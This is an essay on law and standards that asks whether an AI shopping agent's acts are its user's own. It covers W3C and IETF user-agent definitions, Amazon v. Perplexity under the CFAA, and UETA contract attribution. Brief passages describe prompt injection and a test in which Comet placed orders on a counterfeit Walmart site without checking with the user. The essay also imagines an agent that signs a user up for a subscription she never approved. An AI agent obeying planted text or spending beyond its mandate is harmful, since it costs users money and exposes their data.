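# Should an AI agent's actions be treated as its user's own actions?

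## What a user agent is, and what changes when software plans for itself

A user agent is a program, such as a web browser, that contacts websites on a person's behalf. When someone types an address or clicks a link, the browser sends a request to the site's server, which sends back a page. Site owners, engineers and lawyers ordinarily treat that request as the person's own. If a customer presses "buy" in Firefox, for example, they treat the customer as the buyer. This habit rests on the user-agent presumption, the rule that what a software tool does on a person's behalf counts as that person's own act. Like a legal presumption, it holds until someone shows a good enough reason against it.

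The rule is harder to apply to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a goal, plans its own steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser. The person who gives it the goal may never see the pages it visits. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, has already used the comparison in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a suit over an AI agent that shops on Amazon.

In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. Calling a program an "agent", as engineers do, does not make it an agent in this legal sense.

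### The two definitions

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's protocols. Its standard for messages between browsers and servers, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110), defines a user agent as any client program that initiates a request. Browsers are a small percentage of these programs. Others include spiders (programs that crawl the web from link to link), command-line tools, billboard screens and light bulbs. A program counts as a user agent even if no person is using it when it sends the request. Larry Masinter asked the group revising HTTP to check that "user agent" appeared only where there was a user, and Fielding (2009) quoted his request on the group's mailing list, but the definition stayed broad.

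Under the standard, a GET request, which fetches a page, is "safe", meaning that the client asks only to read. If the server does something more, the client "cannot be held accountable for it", since the client never asked for it. Clicking on an advertisement is safe even though the click costs the advertiser money. If a site owner puts a delete command behind an ordinary link and a crawler follows it, the owner is responsible for the deletion. This protection doesn't cover POST requests, which are the usual way to submit an order form.

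Requests normally name the program that sent them. If a program gives another program's name, the server may assume that the user wants pages suited to that other program. This assumption treats the software's conduct as evidence of the person's wishes, though it affects little more than the format of a page.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's other main standards body, uses a narrower definition. *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 22 October 2026), a note from the consortium's Technical Architecture Group, defines a user agent as software that interacts with outside websites on behalf of its user, whether it only displays pages or performs "actions requested or authorized by the user". Its examples include generative AI systems that act on websites.

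On their account, a user agent owes its user three duties. Protection means that visiting a page should not by itself let the page change the user's computer, and that sites should receive only data that fits the user's preferences. Honesty means explaining what is happening in terms the user can understand, including what the software did automatically and the consequences. Loyalty means putting the user's interests above everyone else's, including those of the software's maker.

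The August draft of Yasskin and Capadisli's *Web User Agents* (2026) used "must" throughout in setting out these duties. The October text mostly describes what a user agent does, in the present tense. It also adds a line on honesty that is clearly relevant to AI agents: where users cannot readily observe the software at work, the user agent gives them "meaningful visibility" into its sources, its actions and the outcomes. Neither version is binding, and the consortium does not formally endorse notes of this type.

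The note does not include the user-agent presumption. The software, which in practice means the company that makes it, owes the duties to the user. These duties do not make the user answerable to a website for what the software does. The definition also covers actions that the user "requested or authorized", but when an AI agent buys the wrong thing, the dispute is about whether the user requested or authorized the purchase.

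### Why the presumption suited browsers

A person using a browser makes the choices that matter. She picks the link, reads the page, ticks the box and presses the button. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, a paper on securing AI agents that browse, Iqbal (2026) notes that browsers block sensitive operations such as pop-ups until the user does something, ask her before a site may use the camera, and show the site's origin in the address bar. Browser makers designed these checks for a user who performs each action and sees each page.

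People also know roughly what a browser will do. In *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, Nottingham (2026) calls browsers a form of collective bargaining. Standards bodies negotiate in the open over what a site may do to a visitor, every user gets the same terms, and anyone who dislikes one browser can switch to another. An earlier draft of the W3C note partly credited outside researchers, who can inspect the open-source parts of browsers.

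Public standards do not completely define a browser's behaviour, as Yasskin and Capadisli concede. Browsers word their permission prompts differently and add features, such as reader modes, that no specification requires. Nottingham mentions that Google retained users' data from Chrome's private browsing mode. But the presumption requires only that the browser does not decide which shop to use or what to buy there.

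The consortium holds that AI agents inherit the browser's position, at least as far as duties go. According to W3C's *TAG Note explained* (2026), these duties follow from the software's relationship with its user and do not depend on how the software was built. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, also treats both browsers and AI agents as user agents, and says they need to handle consent, delegation and liability properly. Nottingham had argued in April that AI has "no well-defined user agent role", because no one has settled what an AI agent does and does not do. The assurance users do have comes mostly from ordinary legal protections such as contract and product liability.

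These positions are compatible, since the W3C document describes what an AI agent owes its user and Nottingham describes how little there is to ensure that the agent delivers it. Nottingham's point seems to matter more when deciding whether to hold a user to her AI agent's purchase. It was fair to treat a browser's requests as the user's own partly because she could know beforehand what the browser would do when she clicked.

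### From the instruction to the purchase

Suppose Ana tells her AI agent to reorder toner for under $60. It buys a $49 cartridge that comes with a monthly subscription, and she notices only after three charges totaling $147. The example doesn't specify whether the store displayed the subscription terms plainly, whether it could tell that the shopper was software, or whether the agent sent Ana a summary of the order. Each of these facts would matter under some bodies of law.

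Google, in *Computer Use*, a guide for developers who build AI agents on its Gemini models, describes the cycle that such an agent runs through. Applied to Ana's errand, it goes like this:

1. The agent's application sends the model Ana's instruction, some settings and a screenshot of the current screen.
2. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at a given point on the screen, with a short statement of the intent behind it. A separate safety system may classify the action as allowed, as needing the user's confirmation, or as blocked.
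3. If the action is allowed, or Ana confirms it, the application performs the click or types the text.
4. The application takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model, and the cycle resumes at step 2.

The loop ends when the task is complete or something terminates it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes much the same loop for Claude models, "repeated without user input". There, the model can return a short batch of actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot.

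Before step 1, Ana decided to buy toner, set a price limit, picked this AI agent and gave it a way to pay. The software makes the choices inside the loop. At step 2 the model chooses which store to open, what to type in the search box and which result is the right cartridge. It also decides, in effect, whether "under $60" applies to each payment or to the total. A $49 cartridge delivered monthly meets the first limit but exceeds the second by the second month. At some pass through the loop, the model either selected monthly delivery or left it selected.

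Ana also has little control over whether the agent asks her before it acts. Google's safety system classifies the action, and the developer who builds the agent can adjust the policies behind the classification. The model also determines when to stop. If it treats an order confirmation as the end of the job, it won't check Ana's card statement a month later.

Some of the trouble starts earlier, with what the model receives. Iqbal explains that AI agents take in a page as an image, as text derived from its code, or as both. In the text version, an outside company's advertisement and the store's own checkout button are both just text. This also makes prompt injection possible, where someone plants text in a page and the agent obeys it as though it came from the user. A person who lands on an odd-looking shop may hesitate before paying. Iqbal cites a test in which researchers built a counterfeit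 Walmart site and sent Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to order an Apple Watch from it. Some of the time, Comet entered the user's stored address and card number and placed the order within seconds, without checking with the user.

Spiders have always chosen links with nobody watching, and the IETF still calls them user agents, so a defender of the presumption can fairly reply that unattended software is not new. But an engineer configures how a spider behaves while it crawls, and the IETF separates reading from acting so that spiders can work "without fear of causing harm". Ana's agent placed an order, and nobody had written a rule in advance for choosing between a single cartridge and a subscription.

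The HTTP standard does allow settings made in advance to replace a confirmation, "if the user has already made that choice". It is reasonable to say that Ana had made that choice for the first $49, but much harder to say so for the other $98.

Purchases are still a small part of what AI agents do on the web. Le Hegaret cites data from the security company HUMAN showing that in June 2026, 79% of AI agents' visits were to product and search pages and 2.3% were to checkout and payment pages. HUMAN sees only part of the traffic from AI agents, and the total is growing quickly. By Cloudflare's count, daily requests from AI agents rose by more than 1,700% in the year to September 2026.

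### Five questions in one

Ana is the user, the person who gives the AI agent its task. The provider is the company that builds the agent. It usually also runs the model behind the agent, but a developer who follows Google's guide builds an agent on a model that Google runs. The store is the platform, the website or service on which the agent acts. Some disputes also involve a deployer, a business that uses an AI system in its own dealings with customers, applicants or the public. Ana's purchase involves a deployer only if the store used its own AI system to handle the order.

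The question of whose act the purchase was combines several questions. One is who entered the store's site: Ana, whose account it was, or the provider, whose software did the browsing. If the store bans AI agents, the answer affects whom it can complain about. Another is who agreed to monthly deliveries, which decides whether there is a contract for the second and third cartridges. A third is who knew the subscription terms. The model may have processed them without Ana ever seeing them, and it is not obvious that what the software processed counts as something she knew.

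Fault is another question. Ana could have checked her statement sooner, the provider could have built an agent that asks before agreeing to a recurring charge, and the store could have made the subscription easier to spot. The last question is who pays.

The answers can differ. Ana may have entered the site without agreeing to the subscription, and she may have agreed to it without knowing its terms, as people do whenever they accept conditions they have not read. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, also ask who authorised the AI agent, to do exactly what, for how long and under what conditions. Ana plainly authorised hers to buy toner, but she and the store would disagree about what she authorised beyond one cartridge, and for how many months.

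Two legal ideas, attribution and liability, help separate these questions. Attribution means deciding whose act something is. Liability is the legal duty to bear or compensate for a loss. They often occur together and are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even though the bite isn't treated as the owner's act. Conversely, a customer's signature on a contract is her own act, but she may still get her money back if the law gives her a few days to change her mind.

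So a court could treat the subscription as Ana's own act and she could still get her money back under another rule, or it could decide that she never agreed and leave open whether the store or the provider should bear the loss. Komaitis and Chowdhury also worry that as actions pass through chains of agents, platforms and tools, "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice". The store's records might show which AI agent placed the order, when, and on whose account, but not who owes Ana the $98.

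## Amazon v. Perplexity: who enters a website when an AI agent shops there

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, two American courts had to decide in 2026 who enters a store's website when an AI agent does the shopping. Perplexity, an AI startup, makes a browser called Comet, which has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity under a federal anti-hacking law to keep the Assistant out of its customers' accounts. The trial judge sided with Amazon in March, and the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity in August. The courts largely agreed on what Comet does but disagreed about who was visiting Amazon's website.

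### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's computer, as Chrome does. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it runs through much the same loop as Ana's agent. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, receives instructions, and carries them out in her browser. According to *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), an account of the appeal by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Perplexity's servers exchange messages with the Assistant but never with Amazon. Amazon therefore receives requests only from the browser on the user's computer, under her account.

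Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the "user-agent string", the line of a request that names the program. The terms also bar agents from the non-public parts of the site, such as a customer's account pages. Identifying the Assistant this way would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to. Amazon alleged that it therefore couldn't tell Comet's activity from a person's (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026).

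Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives the complaint's version of what followed. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customer accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. It sued on 4 November, after a cease-and-desist letter also failed.

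Amazon argued in its complaint that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful, according to a passage quoted by LexisNexis. Perplexity replied in a blog post that Amazon did not believe in a customer's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", Customer Experience Dive reported.

Comparing the Assistant to an employee was risky for Perplexity, because an employee who runs an errand enters the shop herself, and the shop can turn her away. In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without anybody thinking that Apple is visiting Amazon.

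### What Amazon had to prove

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to punish hackers, but the Act also allows victims to sue. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out, a plaintiff must show that the defendant:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorization, or beyond the authorization it had,
3. and so obtained information
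4. from a protected computer,
5. causing at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

A "protected computer" includes any computer used in interstate commerce, so Amazon's servers qualify. Amazon added a claim under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), which also covers someone who causes a computer to be accessed.

Most disputes under the CFAA are about authorization. Courts have rarely had to ask who the visitor was, as Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*. An AI agent makes the visitor harder to identify, because the user provides the task and the account while another party decides where to click.

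### The trial court: Perplexity needed Amazon's permission

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant before trial. She found that the Assistant entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She held that the users' permission was not enough under *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision.

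Power Ventures ran a rival social network. It had Facebook users' consent to use Facebook's computers for a promotional campaign, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data and pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. If Perplexity is in Power's position, its users' permission has not been enough since Amazon sent its cease-and-desist letter.

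Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She called Amazon's evidence strong but thought the question was close. The order never took effect because she suspended it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold for the length of the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

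### The appeal court: the user went in

At the oral argument, Judge Eric Tung said that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity, and Perplexity is then entering", according to Stockopedia. He added that much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy.

On 4 August the panel, Tung included, chose a different one. Judge Milan Smith's opinion addresses only the first element, access. The Supreme Court had explained in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that accessing a computer means entering it or a part of it, such as a file or database. The panel found that Perplexity's own machines did not communicate with Amazon's, and that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool. Smith wrote that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", with the Assistant's help.

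The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and part of the panel's reasoning was that "whoever" means a person. The statutory definition it cited includes companies and partnerships as well as individuals, but not software. The Assistant is therefore "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it currently is.

This argument rules out the Assistant as the visitor, but not Perplexity, which is a company and therefore a possible "whoever". The judges still had to choose between the user and Perplexity, and they seem to have done so by looking at whose computer contacted Amazon. They accepted that Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but held that those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entering.

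*Power Ventures* did not settle the question of access, because the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and mostly analyzed whether it had permission. The panel also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a trial court held that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Ninth Circuit conceded that the Assistant does more than collect data passively, but as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains, neither Perplexity's servers nor BrandTotal's contacted the platforms.

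The judges also worried that users could face criminal liability. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, a customer who told the Assistant to buy batteries might be a conspirator or an accomplice. The panel thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose shoppers to prosecution. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability.

The holding doesn't fully remove that worry. If the user is the one who enters, she needs authorization, and the panel did not decide whether she has it when she uses a tool that Amazon has banned. *Van Buren* suggests that she does. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to search. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because department policy restricted his reasons for searching, not his access. By the same logic,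 a customer who may open her own account doesn't lose her authorization by using banned software. But the Court left open whether only technical barriers can limit access, or whether contracts and policies can too.

The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, although McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the California statute is broader. It defines access to include "causing input to" a computer. The panel answered that the statute still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. I find this the least convincing part of the decision. The user causes the visit, but Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions about which button to press, so it is natural to say that they cause that input too.

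Amazon also did not meet the other requirements for an injunction. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the panel found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant gives customers a worse shopping experience, but the judges expected that customers would blame the Assistant because those customers had chosen to use it.

Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence. They also left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers. Smith added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

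### Back in the trial court

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case went back to the trial court without an injunction.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit and says that server evidence contradicts what the judges heard, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The August ruling depends on a description of which machine communicates with which, and the panel limited its holding to the record before it. If Amazon can prove that the description was wrong, it can ask for a new ruling on access without asking anyone to overrule the panel.

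Meanwhile, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's AI agent. When people sent Muse to shop on Amazon, the company showed them a popup warning that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use, which customers had agreed to. Constantin observes that both moves rely on contract law, not hacking law.

### Amazon's best arguments

Amazon's argument about disclosure is easy to sympathise with, because it had made its wishes clear and Perplexity designed the Assistant so that Amazon could not readily act on them. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. A store that can't recognise an AI agent can't set conditions for it or find out whether agents are causing trouble.

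Perplexity responds that Amazon wants to suppress a competitor that interferes with its advertising and upselling. Its account and Amazon's could both be true. Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature makes purchases for its users on other retailers' sites, so the same question arises there with Amazon operating the agent. Disclosure has little to do with who entered, since a customer in disguise is still the customer. Concealment bears more on whether the visitor had permission or whether anyone deceived Amazon, and the panel reached neither issue.

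I think Amazon's better argument on access is that Perplexity's servers actively direct the Assistant inside password-protected parts of the store. Safari fills in an address on a form that the customer has chosen to complete, but Perplexity's system may also choose the product and the route to the form. This difference between browsers and AI agents makes the user-agent presumption doubtful. The panel dealt with it mainly by saying that instructions alone are not entry, but didn't explain how much steering would count as entry.

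If the complaint is accurate, Perplexity's update to get past Amazon's August 2025 barrier looks more like defeating a lock than ignoring a notice. Wu replies that the barrier was not a lock in the relevant sense, because the customers' passwords still worked and Amazon objected only to their software. On this view, the barrier was a term of service "dressed in code". That is a reasonable reading of *Van Buren*, but Wu acknowledges that the Supreme Court left open what counts as a gate.

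The panel considered Amazon's evidence of cyber-risk limited. Comet sends screenshots of private account pages to another company, AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, and Comet had placed orders on the counterfeit Walmart site that Iqbal described. But Amazon had to show a likely and irreparable injury to itself, and the fake store mostly endangered the user. A full trial could produce better evidence, though evidence of danger would support a negligence claim more than the claim that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's site.

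### When the agent runs on the provider's servers

Many AI agents don't work inside the user's browser. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, carries out tasks on "its own virtual computer". If Ana's agent had worked this way, she would have given the same instruction, and the store would have received the same clicks under the same account. But the provider's machine would have contacted the store directly rather than through Ana's laptop.

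The panel's first question would then get the opposite answer. The provider could still win, because the plaintiff would have to prove the other elements, and a court might decide that a rented browser in a data centre is the user's tool, though the panel's reasoning does not lead to that conclusion. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit, and Ropes & Gray gives similar advice.

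A rule based on where the browser runs has some advantages. A provider can apply it before launching a product, and it fits the idea that access means entry. A court can also check the connections without reconstructing what a model was doing. But Ana decided just as much in both versions, and the effect on the store was the same. If the presumption is meant to track whose act the visit was, the browser's location is a poor guide. I would treat the ruling as good authority for agents that run on the user's machine and as little guidance on other agents.

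### Whose errand was it?

Wu, a lawyer writing for the digest of Harvard's law and technology journal, proposes a test that gives the same answer in both places. Courts would ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, they would presume that the provider shares whatever right of entry the user has. The platform could rebut this presumption by showing that a particular access served the provider's own ends.

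The proposal has some precedent. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), Rimini, a support company, used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for customers who had a licence to them. Oracle's terms banned this method. The Ninth Circuit held that Rimini did not violate the California statute, because the customers were generally entitled to the materials and Rimini was acting for them. Wu also draws on the law of legal agents, under which delegated power covers only the task and what is necessary or incidental to it. The provider can hold or exceed that power, but the software can't, because it is not a person.

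The exception is for a provider that uses the user's access for something other than her task. A user who asks for a purchase plausibly accepts that the provider will process her screenshots to make it, but she doesn't thereby agree to let the provider use her login for its own commercial projects. Wu finds no such use in the Perplexity record, since Judge Chesney herself found that the Assistant sent data to Perplexity's servers to perform the tasks users had asked for.

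The table applies the three approaches to four situations. The courts have ruled only on the first, and the other entries are my extrapolations.

| Situation | Trial court | Ninth Circuit | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent shops in the user's browser, as she asked | The provider enters and needs the store's permission | The user enters | The provider shares the user's permission |
| The agent runs the same errand from the provider's servers | The provider enters and needs the store's permission | Undecided | The provider shares the user's permission |
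| The provider also uses her session to collect prices for its own business | The provider enters and needs the store's permission | Undecided, and may depend on the provider's control | The provider needs permission of its own |
| Planted text sends the agent to an account page that the user never asked for | The provider enters and needs the store's permission | Probably the user enters, if the agent is in her browser | Probably the provider shares the user's permission |

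Wu's test works best on the third row. A price-collecting scheme is the provider's project wherever the browser runs, and a rule based on which machine runs it could miss that. But the provider's role is hard to prove. The store sees requests but not the instruction behind them, so it may have to sue to find out what the agent was told to do. Wu accepts this and relies on traffic analysis and on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. Motives can also be mixed. A provider might earn a commission on the product its agent picks, or keep the session to train its next model, while still getting the user her toner.

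The fourth row, where an agent obeys planted text, is more awkward. The agent is serving the attacker rather than the provider, so Wu's exception doesn't apply, and the visit counts as authorized to the extent that the user's own visit would be. The same goes for plain mistakes. When Ana's agent selected monthly delivery, it wasn't doing what she wanted, but it may not have been serving the provider either.

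Wu could fairly answer that mistakes should be sorted out under contract and tort law rather than a criminal statute. I agree as far as hacking is concerned. That means we can use the errand test to decide who had the right to enter Ana's account, but not who should pay for the subscription.

Wu objects that the trial court's approach gives every platform a veto backed by federal criminal law, because any site could turn an agent's visits into potential hacking just by sending a letter. This seems right to me, and it is a good reason to keep the CFAA narrow, even for those who think Amazon should be able to exclude the Assistant by other means.

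### Who pressed the button

In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, discusses two similar questions that courts have faced before. One involved Cablevision, which offered customers a video recorder that ran on the company's equipment instead of on a box in their homes. The court had to decide whether Cablevision or the customer made the copy when a customer recorded a programme. It held that the customer did, because she pressed the button.

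*Cablevision* helps providers that run agents on their own servers, because the act was still the customer's even though the machines belonged to the company. But a customer who presses "record" has picked the programme. Ana's instruction was also a button press in a sense, but she did not pick the store or the subscription.

The Supreme Court later considered a similar question in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo rented each subscriber a tiny antenna and streamed broadcast television to her when she chose a programme. The Court held that Aereo itself was performing the programmes, even though the subscriber pressed the button, largely because its service closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had meant copyright law to cover. Both cases depended on the wording of copyright law, so neither settles what "access" means under the CFAA. But they show that courts can attribute the same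 kind of click to different actors, depending on the statute's purpose.

Goldman's other case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), is closer to Amazon's situation. As he understands the murky facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software that snatched up scarce tickets. The brokers ran it, but RMG kept helping, for instance by relaying their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

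Goldman asks whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would now limit Ticketmaster to claims against the brokers, or whether *RMG* shows that Amazon should beat Perplexity on some other theory. He suspects that a provider becomes the relevant actor once it does enough to help its users act, and that nobody yet knows how much is enough. Perplexity's help is more continuous than RMG's, because its servers supply the next step throughout the task. But RMG's customers were brokers buying up scarce tickets, while most of Comet's are presumably people buying ordinary things from a store that wants to sell them.

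### Where this leaves the user

Amazon has several claims left to try. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here the servers) and tortious interference, which could cover inducing customers to break their agreements with Amazon. Contract claims can also be powerful. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn profiles was not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. But the trial court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, according to Ropes & Gray, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

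But hiQ was sued over its own conduct. After the August ruling, the person most clearly in breach of Amazon's terms is the customer, because she agreed to them and the visit counts as hers. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users, including under the hacking statutes. A hacking claim looks weak after *Van Buren*, at least where the customer has a valid account. A contract claim looks much stronger, though it would be unusual for a shop to sue its customers. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed anyone's account for using the Assistant.

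Goldman is uneasy about both outcomes. If every site can bar tools through its terms, people may get into legal trouble during ordinary browsing because they didn't read each site's terms. If sites can't, a clear refusal like Amazon's has little legal effect, even though operators need some way to block hostile traffic.

For now, treating the visit as the customer's own protects Perplexity from the hacking claim and leaves her responsible under her agreement with Amazon. She may not know that Comet hides the Assistant from Amazon, and she had no part in that decision. If Amazon starts closing accounts, she would lose access to her orders and returns.

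## The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act: whether a contract made by software binds its user

Even if Ana is the one who entered the store's site, she may not have agreed to monthly deliveries. Whether she did depends on contract law. The main American statute on contracts made by software, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), is older than the AI agents it now has to cover. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws issued it in 1999 as a model text and recommended it to every state. Twenty-three states had adopted it by December 2000 (Gabriel 2000), and every state except New York has now done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

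The commissioners mainly wanted to stop people from escaping a deal just because it was electronic. They left ordinary contract law in place and wrote that UETA is "NOT a general contracting statute". The act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, such as an order placed on a website.

State legislatures enact the numbered sections, often word for word. Section 14 in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* is almost identical to the model. Legislatures do not enact the official comments that the commissioners published with the sections, but courts often consult them, and the comments matter a good deal because the sections are short.

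### Whose order it is

Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to one, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". The drafters' examples are a bookseller's website that takes and confirms orders, and a carmaker's computer that orders parts when its stock data fall within set limits. Ana's AI agent fits this definition because it chose the cartridge and placed the order without her looking. If it had stopped at the order page and Ana had clicked to approve, her click would have been her own signature, and the dispute would be about what the page showed her.

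Under section 9, an electronic record such as an order is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". That is nearly circular, but the drafters explain in a comment that a person's acts include those of her human agents and those of her electronic agent, "i.e., the tool, of the person". They give three examples of purchase orders attributable to the buyer: she types her name in an email, an employee types it with her authority, or her computer issues the order when it receives certain inventory data. The drafters wanted to ensure that orders would be attributed to "the person operating or programing the machine" rather than to the machine.

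The toner order is better attributed to Ana than to the provider that built her agent. It carried her name, account and card, and elsewhere the drafters refer to the "user of the machine" and the "employer of a tool", which both describe her. A very literal reader could make a weak case for the provider, because the carmaker both programs and operates its software, while Ana only operates hers. The drafters don't seem to have been thinking about a consumer who runs errands with another company's software.

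A person can rebut attribution by showing forgery, fraud or some "other invalidating cause". The comments also mention a claim that a hacker intervened, which a store could answer by showing that its login checks worked. Prompt injection fits these exceptions less clearly. If an attacker's planted text had caused Ana's agent to order the toner, every check on her password and card would have passed, because the order came from her own agent in her account. She would have to argue that the text was a kind of fraud that rebuts attribution, and the drafters gave no example like it.

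Even if the order is attributed to Ana, she may not owe the disputed $98. Under section 9(b), the order's effect depends on "the context and surrounding circumstances", on any agreement between the parties and on other law.

Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. This covers Ana's purchase, because the store's automated checkout is also an electronic agent. The drafters wrote the section to defeat the argument that no human intended the deal. In their view, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". But the section provides only that a contract "may be formed" this way, and it leaves the terms to ordinary contract law.

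In their introductory note, the commissioners wrote more categorically that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine" whether or not a person reviewed the transaction. Yet in the same note they left law outside UETA to determine whether a record is attributable to someone. They could hold both positions because they believed that other law already made people responsible for their tools, and that UETA only had to extend this rule from paper to electronic transactions.

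Congress took a similar approach a year later in the E-SIGN Act (U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*). Under the Act, nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not explain when an action is legally attributable to a person. It left other rules about people's rights and obligations unchanged and allowed a state's version of UETA to replace the federal rule.

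The federal definition of an electronic agent in the U.S. Code also differs slightly from UETA's. It requires only that no individual reviewed the action "at the time", so a user who reads her agent's order summary the next morning has still used an electronic agent.

Under E-SIGN, Ana therefore cannot reject the subscription merely because software ordered it, but the store still needs a rule that attributes the software's action to her. In most states, the store would rely on section 9 and then on the general law that the drafters assumed. In New York, it would have to rely on that general law more directly.

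### A tool with no will of its own

In Comment 5 to section 2, the drafters justified the whole scheme by calling an electronic agent a tool. Whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, they reasoned, because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". They wrote UETA on the assumption that such a program can perform only "within the technical strictures of its preset programming".

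UETA's drafters predicted that developers might, during the Act's useful life, create programs able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", which could learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves. If that happened, courts "may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

In the comment, the drafters state the factual assumption behind the rule and warn that it may stop being true, which drafters don't often do. That gives Ana an argument that the sections alone do not. If she is responsible for the tool because it has no will and cannot leave its preset programming, that reason is weaker for software that picks the shop and the payment plan. A court that still wanted to hold her to the subscription would need another reason.

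The store could reply that the drafters anticipated autonomous programs and did not exempt them. But the word "accordingly" is ambiguous. A court could read the definition broadly enough to include autonomous programs, or it could decide that a sufficiently autonomous program is no longer an electronic agent. The broad reading makes more sense, because section 14 protects contracts made by software, and users who are happy with their agents' purchases need that protection too. A court can still treat Ana's agent as an electronic agent without assuming that she intended everything it did.

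It is debatable whether her agent matches the drafters' prediction. The model behind it does not usually rewrite itself during an errand, but the agent does choose its own steps, which seems hard to describe as preset programming. The store could argue that the provider's training and settings are the programming.

The prediction came from Allen and Widdison (1996), two law lecturers at Durham University whom the drafters quoted. *Can Computers Make Contracts?* imagines a widget merchant whose computer sets prices by a formula it has developed for itself. A stranger orders some widgets, and the computer accepts the order, ships them and debits the stranger's bank account. The computer cannot be a party to the contract because it is not a legal person. The merchant can be a party, but he never learns of the sale, so it is difficult to say that he intended it.

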